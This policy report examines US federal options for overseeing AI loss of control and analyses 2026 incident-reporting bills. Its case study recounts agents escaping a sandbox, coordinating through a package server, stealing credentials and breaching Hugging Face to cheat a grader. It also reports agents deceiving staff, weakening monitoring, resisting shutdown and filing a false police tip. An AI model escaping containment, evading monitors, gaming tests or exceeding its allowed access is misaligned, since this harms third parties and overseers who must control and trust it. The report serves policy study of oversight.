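# Minimal options for US federal oversight of AI loss of control: a reporting office, standby powers and if-then laws

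## What does loss of control mean, and who in Washington is responsible for it?

Loss of control, in AI policy, is a situation in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense. No US federal agency has a legal duty to detect, investigate or end such an event. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would change this. The most demanding would have the government test or approve models before release. Much lighter ones would create an office that only collects reports, grant emergency powers that go unused until something goes wrong, or make safeguards compulsory once a model can do a particular dangerous thing. It is unclear whether the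 lighter bills can spare developers most of the cost of regulation and still leave the government able to act in time, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of event.

### Small cases and the large one

An event counts as loss of control only if it meets both halves of the definition. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice acts against its developer's intentions, but the developer can correct it. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank has the model under control, so policy people call that misuse. A company that could switch a model off but does not know that it needs to does not "reliably" control it.

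In the catastrophic version of loss of control, nobody can shut a system down, and it is capable enough to do harm on a very large scale. Nobody has observed this, but some elements of it have appeared separately. Semafor reports that models have already tried copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives and disabling the off switch, all of which are ways a model could resist a shutdown. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic took the possibility seriously enough to warn investors, in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

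There has been a run of small cases in 2026. In July OpenAI described a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company then paused the model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions this only briefly, because a bigger incident became public the next day. Later disclosures involved agents, which are models that work through a series of steps on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic revealed in October that its agents had submitted a made-up tip about a killing in Philadelphia, tried to get visas through the State Department's website and evaded a charge for public data held by a state government. The same month OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and taken steps to weaken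 the company's monitoring.

None of these did much damage. They differ from the catastrophic case in duration and reach, and one could reasonably ask whether the same term should cover both. The best case for using the same term is the one that started most of the legislation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. No human had told them to do this. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, along with a longer technical report. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation of the models' behavior the same day.

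OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI had left off many of its public products' safeguards to measure the most a model could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The one exception to this isolation was that agents could install software packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted itself and that was connected to the internet.

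The trouble began two months earlier, in training. On May 12 an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator rights over it, patched the known holes and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know about the message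 board, although responders had identified it in June.

The fix lasted about a day. On July 8 agents found another hole, got back onto the internet and rebuilt the board by writing messages into the names of folders. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others to use. Over the next three days agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full administrative access on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. From July 13 they also turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that inside OpenAI they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

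The agents did all this to try to cheat on a test, having inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Most of them already had the flag, but some had read the ExploitGym paper online and concluded that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. The agents continued the intrusion even after writing in their reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

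On July 16, *Security incident disclosure* (2026) by Hugging Face, the victim, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on July 19. Its staff connected this to Hugging Face on July 20 and notified Hugging Face, and OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part on July 21. OpenAI first referred to a "pre-release model", then clarified on July 28 that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller role.

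The episode seems to count as a temporary loss of control, though it was a long way from a permanent one. It meets the first half of the definition because OpenAI did not want its models to attack another company. The second half is less clear. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could end the episode by stopping the evaluation runs and locking away the prototype's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But its first attempt at a fix had failed within days, and for eleven days after July 8 it did not know there was anything to stop.

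The episode's relevance to the catastrophic case is more contestable. The agents' safeguards were reduced by design, and they were only trying to get an answer key. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have caught them. But developers run every frontier model internally before anyone outside sees it, often under looser rules than the public version, and this one was never going to be released. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

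Between July 16 and July 21, an official who read Hugging Face's notice could learn that AI agents had broken into an American company, but not whose agents they were. No federal office was responsible for asking the frontier developers whether the agents were theirs.

### Who has which job

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the nearest thing to a responsible office. It is the former US AI Safety Institute under a new name (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, evaluates foreign models and, in theory, coordinates other agencies on AI risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute assigns it any of these tasks, and that nobody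 in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to its findings.

CAISI is also very small compared with the companies it tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, which is compatible because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

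In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. Between the two departures, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

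President Trump then issued an executive order that renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence" across the government, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with the order. This report keeps the name CAISI, which was in use when Congress wrote its 2026 bills. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A month later, ABC News reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings. Others think that being close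 to the president might bring the center influence and money, which is hard to rule out, since it had little of either where it was.

The government showed in 2026 that it can restrict AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, however, was a bystander. It seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the block, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

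Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the formal framework for frontier models. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, seven weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the arrangements. These agencies were to work with NIST and White House officials to build a classified process for benchmarking what advanced models can do, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The NSA decides which models the framework covers, and developers may then give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).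 An earlier draft set this period at 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives objected that the longer period would slow their releases.

The order is of limited use against loss of control because it is entirely voluntary and provides early access to a model only in the 30 days before release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, so even a fully cooperative developer would have had no occasion to hand it over.

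More voluntary measures followed in the autumn. On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). ABC News reports that the administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That month CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly released ten voluntary practices that are relevant to loss of control, since they cover handling incidents while companies train or test agents. The Federal Trade Commission has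 meanwhile subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, Lau and colleagues report. The FTC has legal powers, but it is investigating whether the companies broke consumer protection law.

At least five federal bodies now have some role in addressing AI loss of control, but none has a statutory duty to deal with a model that its developer cannot control.

### From no designation to prior approval

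The possible arrangements differ in how much the government may do before anything has gone wrong. The lightest is no designation, where no law or executive order names an office as responsible for the risk. The United States is roughly in this position now, though it also has the voluntary arrangements. The heaviest is pre-deployment approval, where a developer may not release a model until an agency has approved it, much as with a new drug.

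Two Senate bills are examples of heavy oversight. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, would have created a Commerce Department office to review frontier models' safeguards before deployment. It focused mainly on misuse (biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats) and lapsed when that Congress ended. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that explicitly covers loss of control. According to Biometric Update, it would require the Energy Department to start testing models within 90 days of enactment. The department would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only frontier models cross, for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior". When Trump signed his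 voluntary order in June, Hawley supported it but told Roll Call (2026) that he "would go farther" and make the reporting and monitoring mandatory.

Three lighter options lie between these ends.

- A reporting-only office is an office that a law or executive order designates for the risk. It may collect, analyse and pass on information, but it may not restrict a model.
- A standby power is a legal power that exists in advance but that officials may use only after a stated trigger, which can be a fact (a death toll, say) or an official finding of danger.
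- An if-then law has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". The duty begins when a model reaches the capability threshold, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The three options are only loosely ordered by strictness. A standby power can lead to a shutdown order, which is harsher than anything in a typical if-then law, but it may require almost nothing of anyone in a year when it isn't used. An if-then law binds developers every year once their models are capable enough.

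The stage of a model's life cycle that a law covers may matter as much as how strict the law is. An approval rule that applies only to deployment would have missed OpenAI's prototype, as the June order did, while a modest duty to report incidents during testing could have caught it.

### The 2026 bills

Four House bills from the summer of 2026 matter most here. They do not fit neatly into the three options, and two combine several.

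| Bill | Sponsors and date | What it would mainly do | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333 | Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd, Don Beyer; June 18 | Set up a voluntary reporting program at NIST | House Science Committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 | Nathaniel Moran; June 25 | Make certain developers report to the Commerce Secretary | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
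| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran; July 23 | Give Homeland Security a standby power to order a shutdown or slowdown, and require incident reports | Introduction in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others; July 23 | Set duties by size of developer, with outside evaluation and emergency orders | House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to Science |

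The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) both predate the Hugging Face disclosure, according to their congressional records. The other two bills, the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act, came two days after it. Lieu cited the hack as the reason for urgency on the kill switch bill, as Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act came out of a much larger discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June (covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). That draft would also have preempted state AI laws, meaning federal law would have displaced them, for three years. Transformer judged that preemption all but killed the draft's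 chances in this Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass the draft in pieces, one of which is the FRONTIER Act, as the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), makes clear. According to the section-by-section summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the act's emergency orders could reach a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, so they could in principle cover a prototype like OpenAI's.

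Another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would help whichever option Congress chose, because it would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Science Committee debated and amended the bill at a markup in the last week of June.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) counted eleven AI bills that had cleared House committees by September 17 and none that had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act seems not to have cleared committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported in late August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pressing for a September markup and new language on containment. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed it as pending in committee in early September, and Lau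 and colleagues still described it as a proposal at the start of November. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which safety advocates attacked as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of these bills has much time left. Any that have not become law when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them, under new numbers, in a quite different Congress.

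The November elections gave Democrats both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), put the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Some of the winners want far more than a minimal option. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models, according to Marwick's *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026). The party leaders' positions are less clear. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, who won reelection as the Senate Democrats' leader on December 1 against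 a rival who had backed a joint committee on AI, has not said whether he supports one.

Modest bills still have the best chance of becoming law. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. They are also well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, and Trump promised in September that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Designation is the only step on the scale that doesn't need a vote in Congress, because a president can name a responsible office by executive order. Clayton's assessment, due around the end of January, would be an obvious occasion to do so.

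## What would an office that only monitors and reports do?

A reporting-only office would have little to analyze unless developers told it what was going wrong inside their companies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after a breakout. OpenAI, for instance, wrote its own framework for reporting misaligned behavior and released it in September along with reports of six new incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

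In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for this (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." But the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). A developer that ignores it could seriously displease the president but does not risk a fine.

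The most useful product of that month may be the definition of a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST published with the NSA and CISA. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's instructions caused it. The definition is broader than loss of control because it includes cases where the operator can easily stop the agent.

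Anthropic's visa application incident fits this definition well. According to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. The model had left the area in which it was supposed to work, but it hadn't hacked anyone or been hacked.

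### What would developers have to report?

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would make disclosure a legal duty. It is the closest thing in Congress to a reporting-only option because it would give the Commerce Secretary strong powers to get information but none to restrict a model. Moran's office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the US "has had no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong."

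The Secretary would first have to decide which models and developers the duty covers. The bill gives the Secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and it contains no compute threshold. In setting the thresholds, the Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model could perform the reportable activities the bill lists. This is a little circular, since the government would learn about those abilities largely from the reports.

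A bigger ambiguity could be settled with one more sentence in the bill. The bill defines a covered model as one "designated by the Secretary", but doesn't say whether the Secretary would designate every model above a threshold or list models by name. A threshold would automatically bring an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's under the duty, while a list couldn't include a prototype that Commerce had never heard of.

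The developer of a covered model would have to report:

- behavior in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, or gain access it should not have;
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy weights out on its own;
- an ability to materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
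- an ability, shown without prompting, to speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- an ability to help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise build;
- near misses, where one of the above was likely and would have been dangerous, but luck or an outsider prevented it.

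The Secretary could add further categories by regulation.

This list mixes events with abilities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of how such systems work in nine safety-critical settings, uses a narrower working definition of an incident: an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. A theft of weights happens on a particular day, so a deadline for reporting it makes sense. But the ability to speed up AI research arrives gradually, and OpenAI already has agents doing its internal coding. It's hard to say when a developer would first "know" that its model had this ability, or whether it would need to report every later model that had it too.

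The first category, which matters most for loss of control, has no minimum severity. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that works around a file permission, since the agent has tried to get around a safeguard. A large developer might see such behavior constantly. Commerce's regulations would have to narrow the category, or the office would have to pick out serious incidents like the Artifactory message board from a great many trivial reports.

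The near-miss category has the opposite problem, since it leaves out cases where the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. NIST's definition of a near miss has no such exclusion, and Hoefer argues that a large collection of close calls could show which safeguards work. The exclusion matters less for loss of control than for weapons or hacking, because the first category already covers attempts, even those a safeguard stopped.

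### The seven-day clock

A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for anything that poses an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The first report could be incomplete, with supplements to follow. It would have to cover, as far as the developer knew, what happened, when the developer found out, which safeguards failed and the implications for national security or public safety.

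The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what such an office would achieve. An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the agents' internet access around May 26, so a report would have been due around June 2, more than five weeks before agents started on Hugging Face.

OpenAI might have tried to use an exemption in the bill, but the exemption probably would not have applied. It excuses behavior that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. In OpenAI's favor, ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, the prototype was not in production, and OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have caught the agents. But the May events happened in training, and no one designed ExploitGym to elicit attacks on OpenAI's own package server.

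An office that received this report in June could not have ordered OpenAI to stop anything, but it could have asked whether the hole was closed and what else the agents had been doing on the server. Writing the report might have had a larger effect inside OpenAI, because someone there would have had to ask colleagues what they knew. The people who led the company's response in early July did not know what responders had found out a week earlier.

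A seven-day reporting deadline does not shorten the time a developer takes to notice an incident. According to Hoefer, a model sent Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police found out in early October. The deadline would have affected only the last step. It also would not have shortened the eleven days in July when OpenAI did not know that its agents were loose again. The bill does not require developers to monitor their models, and a company that watches its agents less closely will have less to report. The phrase "reasonably believes" covers a developer that ignores evidence it already has, but not one that never looked for any.

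The Secretary would have 48 hours after receiving a report of imminent or ongoing risk to inform ten members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. The bill also sets a 30-day deadline for other reports, but there seems to be an error in a cross-reference. As written, the deadline covers only the supplements and not the original reports.

To enforce this duty, the Secretary of Commerce could inspect a developer's records, subpoena documents and witnesses, investigate abroad and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. If OpenAI had been under this duty and had stayed silent from June 2 until its public disclosure on July 21, the maximum penalty would have been nearly $100 million.

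Commerce could use these powers only to establish whether a developer has complied with the reporting law. That is narrower than a power to find out why an incident happened, but the two overlap a good deal because a report must include the causes the developer knows of. The powers would have been useful in the days after July 16, when Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose agents they were. Commerce could have demanded records from every covered developer on the grounds that one of them had probably failed to report something.

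### Does shielding developers buy candor or waste the information?

The most contestable part of the AI Incident Reporting Act is its limits on how the reported information can be used. Prosecutors and private plaintiffs could not use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, or obtain it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. The same protection would cover drafts and messages that the developer created solely to prepare the report. A broader clause would bar every federal, state and local government from using the information to "regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer. The reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

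There are three exceptions. Any agency may use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce may use it to enforce the reporting duty. A developer also remains liable for the underlying incident if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

The argument for this shield is that a frank report can be used against the company that writes it. Hoefer observes that it may lay out exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. Hoefer also cites work from the think tank GovAI that recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports. Aviation has long offered people some protection in exchange for such reports. The administration may be moving in the same direction. Emergent's *White House Eases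 AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's news page, reports that the Super Intelligence Force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

Immunity for companies that report may still be useful under Moran's scheme, even though reporting is mandatory and the government can fine a company $2 million a day for not doing it. A company's lawyers can meet the requirement with two carefully worded paragraphs, and Commerce may never find out what they left out. If the immunity works, companies will report in more detail.

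The shield may not make companies much more candid, because it doesn't cover material that would exist anyway, such as server logs, internal messages and most post-mortems. NIST's practices call for developers to retain and analyze evidence after an incident, and a company that follows them will produce many documents for purposes other than reporting to Commerce. Even with the shield, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI using such records and its own logs. A cautious lawyer would therefore still have reasons to keep engineers from writing too much down.

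The cost of the shield depends on how fast the danger is moving. In an emergency it should be small, since the public-safety exception is broad. If Commerce or another agency had the legal power to halt a model, it could use a report to justify doing so. (The power itself would have to come from another law.)

The shield causes more problems when there is no emergency. Suppose that forty reports over two years showed the same weakness in how developers isolate their agents. An agency with authority to set a containment standard would want to cite them. The agency could argue that the standard would "prevent" a risk to public safety, developers could argue that it is the kind of regulation the clause forbids, and a court would have to decide. Investigators would have a similar problem. If the Federal Trade Commission read a report and then subpoenaed the company's logs, it would be unclear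 whether the Commission had obtained them "independently".

Barring lawsuits and penalties based on the reports probably protects developers from most of what they fear. Also barring the use of the reports to regulate does less to encourage candor, and it removes one of the main reasons for collecting them. Congress could delete the word "regulate" and keep the other protections.

### The FRONTIER Act's incident reports

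The FRONTIER Act is a much larger bill, but its requirement to report incidents could stand alone as a reporting-only law. The requirement would apply to every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having the facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

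There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

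The bill does not define "loss of control". If the term covers any agent that escapes its sandbox, OpenAI would have had to file a report by about May 29. If it covers only cases where the developer tries to regain control and can't, OpenAI could have patched the server without reporting anything.

Other parts of the bill give only partial guidance. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control" of its developer or user. Its section on state law mentions "loss of control over a deployed model", but the incident definition omits the word "deployed", so a court would probably conclude that internal models count. The developer must also state whether the incident involved internal use. None of these provisions establishes how serious an escape must be to qualify. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write several sets of regulations, but none to define this term,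 and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor, describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

Congress could use NIST's definition of a control incident. It would need to add a severity threshold, or the office would get as many minor reports as it would under Moran's first category. But the definition would cover the visa applications, which neither bill clearly does. The model that filed them was not evading oversight or deceiving anyone, and Anthropic could presumably have stopped it at any time if the company had been paying attention.

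| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 7 days, less for imminent or ongoing risk | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
| Dangerous abilities | Reportable | Not incidents; larger developers assess them separately |
| Near misses | Reportable if luck or an outsider prevented harm | Not covered |
| Reports from employees, victims or the public | No channel | Confidential channel |
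| Power to investigate | Subpoenas, inspections, testimony | Outside assessments of the largest developers |
| Bar on using reports against the developer | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act's public reporting channel would have let Hugging Face file a report on July 16. An OpenAI engineer could have used it in May, although the bill does not protect people who use the channel from being fired. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review reports from the public.

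The bill is weakest on what happens after an incident is reported. A report must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and some description of the event, unless regulations require more. The Under Secretary would have no power to subpoena documents or question engineers. In place of these powers, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety practices. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, and the assessors would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This might work quite well for OpenAI, but a smaller company could have an equally serious incident and tell the government little more than the date and the category.

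The bill also has no shield for developers that report. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and the bill does not stop them from using what they learn in other cases. Developers would therefore have more reason to keep their reports brief, and the office would have less power to make them elaborate. The sponsors could fix this by copying Moran's subpoena power and a narrower version of the shield.

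The bill has one requirement that depends less on anyone noticing an incident. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The large-developer tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. An office that had read OpenAI's summary for the spring of 2026 might at least have known that the prototype existed.

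### Testing models is a different job

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that members took up in June, makes measuring risks the center's main job. The director would set up voluntary agreements with developers to test their models, evaluate American and foreign systems, help develop standards and track how US models compare with those of rival countries. The bill expressly denies the center any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, and the whole arrangement would expire after five years.

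The bill would solve some of the problems CAISI had in 2026. The director would need relevant experience, would take part in any White House process on AI policy, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay scales. It could also publish its evaluations, but would need a developer's consent to publish any that reveal information the developer supplied.

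But none of this would make CAISI the office responsible for loss of control. The named threats are mostly misuse and attacks, such as jailbreaks, model theft, cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The listed duties mention neither loss of control nor incident reports, though the director could choose to look at loss of control under the general heading of national security risks.

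A duty to test and a duty to receive reports produce different knowledge. Testers choose what to look for and can find a dangerous ability before it has hurt anyone, but they see only the models that developers hand over, in conditions that the testers set up. A test of OpenAI's prototype might well have shown that it was good at breaking into servers. It would not have uncovered a message board on OpenAI's package server, because that involved the company's own systems and what agents had done there over two months. Someone at OpenAI had to report it. But reports don't cover dangers that the developer has missed.

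The two jobs need many of the same people. An official who has never tested a frontier model will struggle to tell whether a report describes a nuisance or the first sign of something worse, which is a good reason to send the reports to CAISI. H.R. 9333 comes close to this, but it would place a different kind of reporting at NIST. The House Science Committee's summary page, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a voluntary program and national database for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. A voluntary program suits an outside researcher who has found a bug, but a developer that wanted to hide a model's escape could choose not to take part.

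H.R. 9363 has its own shield for developers, which is blunter than Moran's. No government may use information that a developer shares with the center to regulate the developer's related activities, even to protect public safety. If a voluntary test showed that a model could break out of its containment, officials who wanted to restrict that model would have to leave the finding out of their case. Developers may not volunteer information without this protection, but it has a serious drawback, because the office could hold the best evidence about a dangerous model and officials could not use it to restrict that model.

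### What have earlier reporting duties produced?

The federal government briefly had a mandatory reporting scheme for frontier models under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about planned and current training runs, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found, including any sign that a model could replicate itself. The order did not set up incident reporting, but its reporting duty began before a model existed, which is earlier than in either of the 2026 bills.

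The scheme never became routine. Commerce began by surveying developers and in September 2024 proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reports were confidential, and Commerce does not appear to have published even a count of them, so it is hard to tell whether they changed any official's mind. The episode shows more clearly that a reporting duty one president creates without Congress can be ended by the next. The Federation of American Scientists, which has proposed a federal hub for AI incident reports, wants Congress to guarantee the hub by statute, partly because existing public databases depend on the continued support of the organizations that run them.

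California comes closest to having a working incident channel. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. The FRONTIER Act closely follows this design but would displace SB 53. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists it among the state laws that the act's preemption clause is meant to override.

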